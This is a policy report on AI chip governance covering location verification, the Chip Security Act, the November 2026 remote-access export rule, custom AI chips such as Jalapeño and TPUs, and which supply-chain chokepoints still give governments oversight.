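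Early estimates suggested that location verification would be very cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded that a software-only version was feasible in the near future. Transformer reports the institute's figures as less than $1 million for the firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. Researchers had already demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

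*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged the available tracking methods on their accuracy and security, and on whether a regulator could verify the results and repeat the process. They preferred timing signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, over video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. They expected this system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and to become cheaper than inspections alone as the number of chips grew. It would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but in their view its "significant shortcomings" had received too little attention.

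One shortcoming of location verification is its accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it might not tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, and it can't identify a particular building.

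A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be broken, switched off or on its way to China with smugglers, and only an inspector can find out which. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that honest companies would spend their time reporting such false alarms, while smuggling networks that already hide their customers would keep operating.

A more capable smuggler could attack the chip's signing key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose instead identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. In small tests, their method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

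Nvidia's own system combines signal delay with data from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. Smugglers won't enrol stolen chips, but Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to each direct customer and can ask about any that aren't enrolled. Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement.

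Nvidia would then be checking its own customers, and a finding against one could cost it sales and embarrass it in Congress. To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent party certified by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) run the servers.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and John Moolenaar were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate version would have required advanced AI chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

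Chip companies objected through their trade associations. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill's tracking rules as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 that month.

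Foster says Nvidia told him something different in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that the company's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account would be weak evidence by itself, because they put nothing in writing, Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill. But Nvidia had already acknowledged that its chips could transmit limited data about their location, and seventeen days after the report the company made a location-checking tool compulsory for some customers. It is therefore hard to maintain that Nvidia couldn't build chip tracking, though the industry could still reasonably doubt that tracking would catch many smugglers.

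The version that the committee approved works as follows, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, who quotes its main clauses:

- Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism must help to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.
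- The department chooses the mechanism. Timing signals are one option, and periodic inspections at the customer's site are another.
- By the same deadline, the department must issue a rule on reporting. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering.
- The department must study stronger mechanisms within two years, and may require them up to two years after that.
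- It may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but doesn't have to.

The original bill set a 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms and for reporting. Rehman, a campaigner without legal training who wants a stricter bill, also points out that an operator who can predict a periodic inspection can move chips beforehand. She would make the record of locations compulsory because a future treaty could use it. Her argument is sound, since a treaty that started without such a record would have to reconstruct years of resales.

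The bill also addresses the fear of kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area). The fund describes this as a ban, but the quoted words limit only what the Act itself requires, so a chip designer could still add a kill switch by choice or under some other law. Foreign buyers may therefore find the clause less reassuring than the fund does.

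In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and new limits on chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to it greatly improves the measure's chances of becoming law. But R Street Institute complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that this route has inhibited debate about whether tracking would give attackers a new way into the chips.

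Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills on 3 December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes this as the first sign of his support. Faisal writes that Scott was the last negotiator whose approval the measures needed, and that the text of the defence package could appear within days. As of 5 December the Act is not law, and the final wording may differ from the March version. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill this month, the first mechanisms will be due by December 2027.

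The Act would still apply only to chips abroad. If an American lab trains a model in Texas on chips that never leave the country, it wouldn't have to show anyone where they are.

### The November rule

The Commerce Department's November 2026 licensing rule for overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries is already in force. This is a large change because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows that position without abandoning it.

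The main new task for a chip company is to investigate its customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tells exporters, foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the countries concerned. The customer lists that Nvidia reportedly demands from neoclouds would help with this.

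Whether a chip vendor needs an export licence depends on what it knows when it ships the chips. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A vendor therefore can't protect itself by refusing to collect information. But the more telemetry and customer data it collects, the harder it will be to plead ignorance if a customer turns out to be serving a Chinese company. A cautious vendor might respond by collecting only what the regulations clearly require.

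If a data centre begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to "linked" data centres combined, so an operator can't avoid it just by dividing a customer's work among several sites. Data centres that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

One of the rule's exemptions is for chips used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed. A company that relies on this exemption needs some evidence that its customer is running a recommender. Ordinary telemetry may not provide it, because it can show that a model is being trained but not what the model is for. An attested job record would be more useful.

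Another exemption covers US-headquartered companies in the five countries to which the rule extends licensing. They can receive chips without a licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The exporter's reports give the government some information about American companies' overseas computing, but they cover shipments and don't reveal what a lab plans to train.

The rule could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Nvidia has said it will comply and has asked Congress to give the rule a basis in statute.

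### What the government can demand

A regulator that wanted a designer's knowledge of an American lab would have few ways to get it.

| Legal route | Who has to answer | What it can obtain | A US lab's design briefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | Anyone with relevant records | Existing documents and testimony | Possibly, one case at a time |
| Condition on an export licence | The exporter | Facts about the shipment and the buyer | No, if the chips stay in the US |
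| November 2026 rule | Exporters, foundries and overseas data centres | Customers' ownership and some shipments | No |
| Chip Security Act, if it passes | Companies responsible for chips abroad | Signs of diversion or tampering | No |
| 2024 proposal for cloud companies | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreigners' identities and large training runs | No |

Licence conditions are the most flexible of these because officials can ask for new information without waiting for Congress. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how BIS made one kind of data-centre authorisation depend on proof that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named signal timing as an acceptable method. That authorisation was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which has been repealed. A similar condition could return, but it would apply only to companies that need a licence.

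The 2024 proposal came closer to covering AI development itself. It would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, according to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, did apply to American developers. But both put the duty to report on companies that trained the models or ran the computers, so a chip designer would have had to report only if it also did one of those things.

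The remaining option is a subpoena, which a congressional committee can use to demand documents for any valid legislative purpose, even if no export is involved. A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent this. The Nvidia documents about DeepSeek show that a vendor's files can contain details of a customer's training run. But subpoenas are slow and usually follow a scandal. Senators voted this week to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he misses a hearing on 17 December about Nvidia chips in China, according to a headline in Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan. By the hearing date, the DeepSeek training run that Moolenaar wrote about will be about two years old.

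If Congress required designers to report regularly on what labs tell them, the labs would probably tell them less. A lab could supply a dummy model, or describe a range of possible models instead of the one it intends to train. A reporting duty would work better for what the designer produces itself, such as shipping records, signing keys and firmware, because labs can't withhold those. But this depends on the designer and the lab being different companies.

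## How far AI companies have moved to chips of their own

AI labs still mostly use chips that other companies design. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales up to the end of 2025 at more than 13 million H100-equivalents. That is about 65 per cent of all AI chips sold by then, which totalled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Google's TPUs made up a little under a fifth.

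H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100's. A Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100 and a TPU v7 as about 2.3. The measure leaves out memory bandwidth, so it is a better guide to how much training a company's chips could do than to how many users they could serve.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google owns more AI computing than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these are its own TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle bought most of their computing from Nvidia. The five companies together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

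Owners rent out much of this computing, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates what five leading labs were using in December 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents used | 90 per cent interval | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Trainium2, TPU and Nvidia |
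| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Nvidia |

Google DeepMind was the only one of the five labs with a large supply of chips designed by its own company. Even if it used no other chips, these would make up only about a quarter of the five labs' computing and 8 per cent of all the AI computing sold by then.

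Anthropic had also moved a long way from Nvidia, but to chips that its cloud suppliers designed. Epoch AI thinks Trainium2 probably made up about half of Anthropic's computing, measured by power, with a plausible range of 35 to 70 per cent.

Some of these estimates rest on weak evidence. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI has also had to make large corrections, such as in March 2026, when it cut its estimate of Trainium2 production from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon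 released a figure.

Although Epoch AI published the lab estimates in September 2026, they describe a time when OpenAI had no chip of its own to deploy.

### The main programmes

| Chip | Designer | Design partner | Foundry | Main users | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Broadcom | TSMC | Google, Anthropic | Training and inference |
| Trainium | Amazon | Marvell, Alchip | TSMC | Anthropic, Amazon | Training and inference |
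| Maia | Microsoft | Broadcom for newer chips | TSMC | Microsoft | Mainly inference |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | TSMC | Meta | Mainly ranking posts and adverts |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom | TSMC | OpenAI | Inference |
| Not yet named | Anthropic | Not announced | Possibly Samsung | Anthropic | Probably inference |

Even Google in effect buys its own TPUs, as Epoch AI explains, because Broadcom places the orders with TSMC and sells Google the chips.

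Broadcom also plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic is arranging its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion over five-year leases. Anthropic could then run a chip that Google designed without renting it from Google's cloud.

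Trainium is a much smaller programme than the TPU. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips come to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or less than 5 per cent of the world total. The programme depends heavily on Anthropic, which uses most of these chips. Amazon has trained its own models on Trainium too, though it also used Nvidia chips for Nova Pro, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*.

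Microsoft and Meta have been designing chips for years with less success. Epoch AI leaves their chips out of its totals because the two companies produce far fewer than Google or Amazon. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes both programmes as "not getting off the ground". Microsoft nevertheless said in November 2025 that it would rely more on its own chips, made with Broadcom, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). Meta planned to put a chip called Iris into production in September 2026.

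Elon Musk's companies rely on Nvidia for their largest models. Tesla designs chips for its cars and robots, and Musk said in 2025 that Samsung would make one of these chips, the AI6. But SpaceX, which has taken over Musk's AI lab xAI, fills its data centres with Nvidia GPUs, including those it rents to Anthropic under deals worth up to $120.5 billion.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed Jalapeño to reduce the movement of data, which takes time and electricity. It divided the chip's cores and high-bandwidth memory into matching slices, so each group of cores works mainly from the memory nearest to it. If the software places a model's parameters and KV cache well, the cores seldom need to fetch data from elsewhere on the chip. Inside the matrix units, the parameters stay in place while users' data streams past them, as on a TPU.

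The chip also has a lot of memory bandwidth for its arithmetic. Shan and colleagues give the revised version's peak speed as 13,400 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and its memory bandwidth as 15.4 terabytes per second. A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte and needs two operations for each request, so the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit is:

(0.5 bytes ÷ 15.4 trillion bytes per second) ÷ (2 operations ÷ 13,400 trillion per second) ≈ 218 requests

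The same calculation for an H100 with 8-bit numbers gave about 295. Jalapeño can therefore keep its arithmetic units busy while serving fewer users at once, as long as their conversations are short enough that reading the cache doesn't become the main limit on speed.

Broadcom was the design partner and also supplied the network switches. Celestica helped design the racks, which hold 128 Jalapeños each. OpenAI can link 16 racks into a single network of 2,048 chips.

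Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño run models from DeepSeek and the Chinese lab Moonshot, and they reject some press coverage that described the chip as tailored to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had good reason to keep the design general. Some operators use one pool of chips to read prompts and another to write replies, which is efficient while the mix of work stays the same. When the mix changes, as it does throughout the day, chips in one pool sit idle while requests queue for the other. OpenAI uses a single pool, so every chip has to do both jobs well. The design therefore reflects OpenAI's general knowledge of language models more than the details of its next one.

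#### The August benchmarks

OpenAI published the first detailed benchmarks of its Jalapeño chip in August 2026, at the Hot Chips conference. Jalapeño produced more than 700 tokens per second when running DeepSeek R1 for one user at a time. It reached about 1,400 on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

OpenAI cares most about tokens per megawatt, because it is short of data-centre power. By that measure, Jalapeño did better than Nvidia's Blackwell chips in almost every test that Shan and colleagues report. It also did better than the early results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, which is the fairer comparison because the two use the same generation of memory. In tokens per dollar, Jalapeño and Vera Rubin were about level. Jalapeño has room to improve, because only the Nvidia system used speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them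 together.

However, OpenAI supplied all the numbers. SemiAnalysis staff watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but didn't run their full set of benchmarks. The tests used single prompts of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000, which are easier to tune for than the long sessions of an AI agent. The tests also left out the largest recent open-weight models. The results are good evidence that the chip works and is efficient, but weaker evidence that it will beat Vera Rubin in daily use.

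#### Deployment

Jalapeño will supply only a small part of OpenAI's computing at first. OpenAI told Axios in August that it expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027 (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*). Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 output to come at the end of that year, and they say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts. A rack of 128 chips and the rack of host processors beside it draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power roughly 80,000 chips. Those 100 megawatts equal about 5 per cent of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI already had at the end of 2025.

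OpenAI's Richard Ho told Axios that the company needed so many of the chips itself that it could not foresee when it might sell them. A second generation is well under way, and OpenAI has begun planning a third.

OpenAI will still need other companies' chips for training. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* predicts that OpenAI will use Nvidia's, and says a partnership between the two companies may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. Ho also named AMD among the suppliers OpenAI would keep using.

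### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues say it took about sixteen months to reach the same tape-out, counting from when OpenAI hired the first members of the team.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI hires the first team members | Mid-2024 |
| Initial design, by OpenAI's count | About February 2025 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
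| OpenAI announces the chip | June 2026 |
| First planned deployment | End of 2026 |
| Most of the planned 2027 output | Late 2027 |

The February date comes from subtracting nine months from the tape-out date. It is less clear what happened in the seven months before February. Shan and colleagues write that design work began in mid-2024, so OpenAI may be leaving early architecture work, as well as recruitment, out of the nine months.

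In its announcement, OpenAI also shortens the claim to "from design to production in nine months", which is misleading if readers take production to mean chips in data centres. By its first planned deployment, Jalapeño will have taken about 22 months from OpenAI's starting date, or about 30 from the first hiring. Both are within the 18 to 36 months that Annapurna's Nafea Bshara says a new AI chip takes. OpenAI was very fast for a new team, but a lab that wants its own chip still has to start about two years before deploying it.

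### What AI added to the design

In its announcement, OpenAI credits its own models with speeding up parts of the design but doesn't say how much time they saved. The only measurements are of circuit size. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI says AI assistance made the matrix units 10 per cent smaller and the vector units, which handle simpler arithmetic, 8 per cent smaller. Smaller circuits leave room for more of them, but they don't show that tape-out came sooner. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but also credit heavy spending, practical design choices and a very able team. Broadcom's long experience with TPUs must have helped too.

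The evidence is stronger for software. A new chip needs thousands of lines of low-level code before it can run a model well, and Nvidia's customers have had many years to build theirs. OpenAI had no code for DeepSeek's method of compressing the KV cache until it prepared for the benchmark, when its coding agent, Codex, wrote it without help from the engineers who normally do such work. Throughput at some speeds then more than doubled in under two weeks. TechInsights still considers the software a weak point, but Shan and colleagues think it has proved itself. A year of heavy use by customers would be a better test than any benchmark.

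AI therefore lowers the barrier most for a company that already has a chip and needs software for it. AI may soon help more with the chip itself, because the models OpenAI had before November 2025 were much weaker than today's. Anthropic is preparing to use Claude for verification, the slow work of checking that a design behaves as intended before it is manufactured. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) describes a job notice for building simulations in which Claude can learn verification. The notice emphasizes formal verification, which checks every possible condition instead of a sample.

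Other companies can rent the same AI models, but they still need manufacturing capacity at TSMC, a supply of high-bandwidth memory and enough customers to cover the cost of the design.

### Anthropic's silicon team

Anthropic moved from considering its own chip to hiring for one in about four months. In April 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had no dedicated team and might still decide to keep buying chips from others. In July, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cited three people with direct knowledge of early work on a chip. Constantin's *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (2026) added that the company hadn't committed to a design.

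Anthropic confirmed on 5 August that it was building a team to design chips and models together. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* quotes a job notice for "someone who has shipped silicon", with a salary of $320,000 to $485,000. The company had already hired Clive Chan, who helped build OpenAI's chip programme. Anthropic also said that hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central to its growth.

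Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, relays a claim from unnamed sources that Samsung had won Anthropic's foundry contract, which is best treated as unconfirmed. Samsung could offer an unusual technology, zHBM, which stacks memory directly on top of the logic die. DeepSeek's engineers asked chip designers for this, among other features, in 2025.

If Anthropic matches OpenAI's pace and its hiring began in August, it will reach tape-out around the end of 2027 and deploy its first chips in early 2029. Better AI tools could bring those dates forward. SiliconANGLE and Liu (2026, *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*) both expect the chip to be designed for running Claude cheaply, so Anthropic would probably keep training its models on other companies' hardware.

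### Why companies do it, and what holds them back

The simplest reason for AI companies to design their own chips is cost. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. A company that develops its own chip with Broadcom still has to pay Broadcom's profit margin, but that is lower than Nvidia's.

Designing an AI chip costs roughly $500 million, according to industry sources cited by The Next Web. Suppose a company's own chip does the same work as Nvidia's and costs $15,000 less. The company recovers the design cost after:

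$500 million ÷ $15,000 ≈ 33,000 chips

OpenAI would pass that number well before it reached 100 megawatts. A company that needed only 3,000 chips would save $45 million but spend ten times that on the design. It would also have to pay for software and another design when the first became outdated. This is why custom chips come from the largest cloud companies and labs, and why Anthropic became interested as its revenue grew rapidly.

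Supply is another reason. Wang describes Anthropic's plan as a response to a shortage of processors. A custom chip would only partly ease the shortage, because it needs the same scarce memory as Nvidia's chips and usually the same TSMC production lines. Using Samsung's factories would let Anthropic avoid TSMC. TechInsights points out that having a credible chip of its own also gives a lab more bargaining power with Nvidia, even if the lab makes few of them.

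A lab that designs its own chip can also fit it to its models, whereas a chip built for many customers may have more or less memory than a particular model needs. But the lab has to guess what its models will need two years ahead, and a chip that fits one model too closely may suit the next one badly. Jalapeño's general design limits that risk.

Training is harder to move to new chips than inference. A lab can send some of its users' requests to a new chip and the rest to Nvidia's, but in a large training run all the chips have to work together reliably for weeks. Google and Amazon needed several generations of chips to achieve this.

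Neither the companies nor the analysts who follow them cite avoiding oversight as a reason for designing chips. A company with that motive would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence. The timing is better evidence that avoiding oversight was not the motive. Google's TPU came six years before the US controls on chip sales to China, and Ho publicly called for kill switches and telemetry only two months before Jalapeño's tape-out. The savings alone are enough to explain why other companies followed Google.

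## Which chokepoints custom chips weaken and which remain

The argument that custom chips undermine compute governance has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules on chips work because a few vendors sell to many buyers.
2. A custom chip removes the sale, and with it the outside company that keeps records of the chips and controls their firmware.
3. A chip that its designer uses at home is never exported, so export rules don't reach it.
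4. The largest AI developers are the ones moving to custom chips.
5. Therefore governments are losing leverage over frontier AI development.

Custom chips weaken any rule that needs a vendor to check or alter individual chips. They have much less effect on rules that count chips or stop their manufacture, because the same few factories make both custom chips and Nvidia's.

### Few sellers and many buyers

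Proposals for chip-based oversight rely on chip vendors. CNAS, for instance, wanted the US government to support safeguards built into AI chips, and named Nvidia, Intel and AMD as the companies best placed to research them. A rule binding those three companies would affect even buyers that regulators don't know about.

Nvidia's biggest buyers are well known, though. Nvidia told investors that its top five customers brought in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta. A government could put its questions to those five companies. It might get better answers from them than from Nvidia, which often sells through server makers and whose sales records don't show who is using a chip once its owner rents it out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports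 that Elon Musk's xAI agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. Because xAI still owned every chip, the deal would not have appeared in Nvidia's sales records.

A vendor's records are most useful for the remaining buyers, such as small cloud companies and firms abroad, which a government can't easily question directly. Few of them can switch to custom chips, because a company needs roughly 33,000 chips to recover the cost of designing its own. So vendors are losing sight of the companies that a government can most easily question.

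### What happens to the sale

Custom chips can still involve a sale between companies, as when Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom. Epoch AI used Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. A regulator with Broadcom's invoices could measure that spending far more precisely.

Four of the six main custom-chip programmes, including OpenAI's, use Broadcom as their design partner. A lab with a large enough team could eventually drop its design partner and order chips directly from the foundry, but the foundry would then be the seller.

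The loss of control over firmware is more serious. A chip's designer normally holds the keys used to sign its firmware, so a government that wanted a meter or a location check on a custom chip would need help from the company it was checking. Nvidia can make monitoring a condition of supplying a foreign cloud company, but nobody is in a position to set that condition for the TPUs in Google's own data centres.

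### Chips that stay at home

The third premise is true of chips that stay in the United States, but it has little to do with custom chips. An Nvidia GPU that goes to a data centre in Texas isn't exported either, so a lab that replaces it with its own chip doesn't reduce what export rules cover. The Chip Security Act wouldn't cover either chip.

The government does lose something to bargain with. According to CNAS, BIS asked in October 2023 for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt chips that had it from export controls. That exemption would be worth a great deal to Nvidia, which sells all over the world, but a lab that keeps its chips in the United States would gain nothing from it.

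A chip that ends up in Texas has usually crossed one or two borders first, and the foreign direct product rule extends American export law to those movements. The US government therefore already has some legal authority over the chips that American labs design, which so far it has mostly used to allow the shipments.

More production in the United States would change this. Export law would not apply to a chip made, packaged and installed there, although Congress could regulate the factory directly.

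### Who is leaving

Google and Amazon, which have the largest custom-chip programmes, still buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, up from about 8 per cent the year before, even as that revenue grew fast. One analyst it cites thinks a shortage of TPUs forced Google to buy many GPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own chips are only starting or still years away, will keep training on other companies' hardware.

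The premise could become truer as these two labs grow. Epoch AI puts their combined share of the world's working AI chips at 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025, and offers an illustration in which they quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. Starting from 20 per cent, their share after two and a half years would be:

20 per cent × (4 ÷ 3)<sup>2.5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent

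If the two labs ran half of that on chips they had designed, those chips would provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing. But two and a half years from the end of 2025 is mid-2028, and neither lab plans to come close to that proportion by then. The fourth premise is better read as a forecast for around 2030 than as a description of the present.

### How much a rule on designers would reach

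Suppose a government required Nvidia, and nobody else, to report who has its chips. The duty would cover about 65 per cent of the world's AI computing, measured in H100-equivalents. It would cover much less of Google's. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which a little over 1 million are not TPUs:

a little over 1 million ÷ 5 million ≈ a quarter

If the government put the same duty on Google as a chip designer, the reports would also cover TPUs, which are about 18 per cent of the world total:

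65 + 18 = 83 per cent

Part of that large gain would come from Google reporting on its own use of TPUs. According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud division. If TPUs divide in the same way, Google would be reporting on itself for at least 9 of those 18 percentage points. The other 9 include outside tenants, but also businesses that use Google's Gemini models through the cloud. So a company other than the user would report on at most about 74 per cent of the world's computing.

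Requiring Broadcom to report would avoid some of this problem. Broadcom sells Google its TPUs, so reports from Nvidia and Broadcom would cover roughly the same 83 per cent without either company reporting on its own use. Broadcom could report how many TPUs Google had received, but not which were running Gemini and which Google had rented to customers.

World totals include much computing that no leading lab uses. Epoch AI estimates that five labs used a combined total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI used 3.4 million of these, nearly all Nvidia's. Google DeepMind's 1.6 million were mainly TPUs, and Anthropic's 1.2 million were a mixture, perhaps up to half of them Nvidia's. A duty on Nvidia alone would therefore have covered 55 to 65 per cent of the five labs' computing, not much less than Nvidia's share of the world total, and most of the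 computing it missed would have been Google's.

### When the lab rents its chips

When a lab rents its chips, the supplier can report on the lab's use, whereas Google would be reporting on itself. About half of Anthropic's computing in late 2025 ran on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, including around 500,000 H100-equivalents at a single Amazon campus in Indiana. A reporting duty on Nvidia would miss all of that computing, but one on Amazon would cover it. Amazon designed the chips, runs the data center and bills Anthropic, so it could report how many chips Anthropic had used and for how long.

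Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and also competes with it, so it isn't a neutral witness. But Amazon would be taking a legal risk for its customer's benefit if it filed a false report, and Anthropic's own accounts would have to match Amazon's bills.

The number of outside companies that know about a lab's chips depends on how the lab gets them:

| Arrangement | Example | Outsiders with records |
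|---|---|---|
| A vendor's chips in a rented data centre | OpenAI on Nvidia GPUs at Oracle | Nvidia and Oracle |
| A cloud company's own chips, rented | Anthropic on Trainium | Amazon |
| Another company's chips in the lab's own data centre | Anthropic's planned TPU sites | Google and Broadcom |
| The lab's own chips | OpenAI on Jalapeño | Broadcom and TSMC |
| A cloud company's own chips, for its own models | Gemini on TPUs | Broadcom and TSMC |

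In the first two rows, an outsider knows how much computing the lab uses from day to day. In the last two, an outsider knows roughly how many chips the company received, but little about what happened afterwards. Anthropic's planned TPU sites fall in between, since Google would not run the machines but would still control the chip's design.

A cloud company can also know about work that the lab doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this might add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's computing, and at most 50 per cent. A rule requiring cloud companies to report computing would cover this work, but a rule requiring labs to report the computing they rent would not. No US rule yet requires either kind of report about an American lab.

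### What the suppliers can see

Nvidia's chips and custom chips need the same inputs from further up the supply chain. The suppliers differ in what they could tell a regulator and in which inputs they could withhold.

| Supplier | What it can see | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Foundries (TSMC, Samsung) | Who ordered, which process, the size of the die, the number of wafers | Wafers |
| Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | The number and type of memory stacks, and the buyer | High-bandwidth memory |
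| Packaging firms (mainly TSMC) | The number of finished packages and the memory in each | Packaging |
| Design-software companies | Which companies hold licences, and for which tools | Licence keys and updates |
| Design partners (Broadcom, Marvell) | Much of the architecture, order volumes and delivery dates | Engineering work |

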